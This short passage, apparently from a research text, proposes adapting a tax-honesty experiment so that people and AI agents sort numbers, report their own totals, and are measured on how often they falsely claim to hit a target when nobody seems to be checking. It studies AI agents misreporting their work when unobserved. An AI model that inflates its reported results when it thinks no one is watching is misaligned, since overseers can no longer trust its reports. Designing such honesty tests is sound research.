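Researchers could adapt the tax experiment to study harder tasks. The writers in that experiment earned their income by sorting odd and even numbers, and earned more if they sorted faster and more accurately. In the adapted version, people and agents would do the sorting themselves and report their own totals instead of someone else's income. The researchers would set each person or agent a target that they had reached in half of their supervised rounds, then measure how often they falsely claimed to have reached it when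 nobody seemed to be checking. Sorting numbers is trivial for a current agent, so the researchers would have to limit its steps severely to bring its success rate (p) down to 50%.
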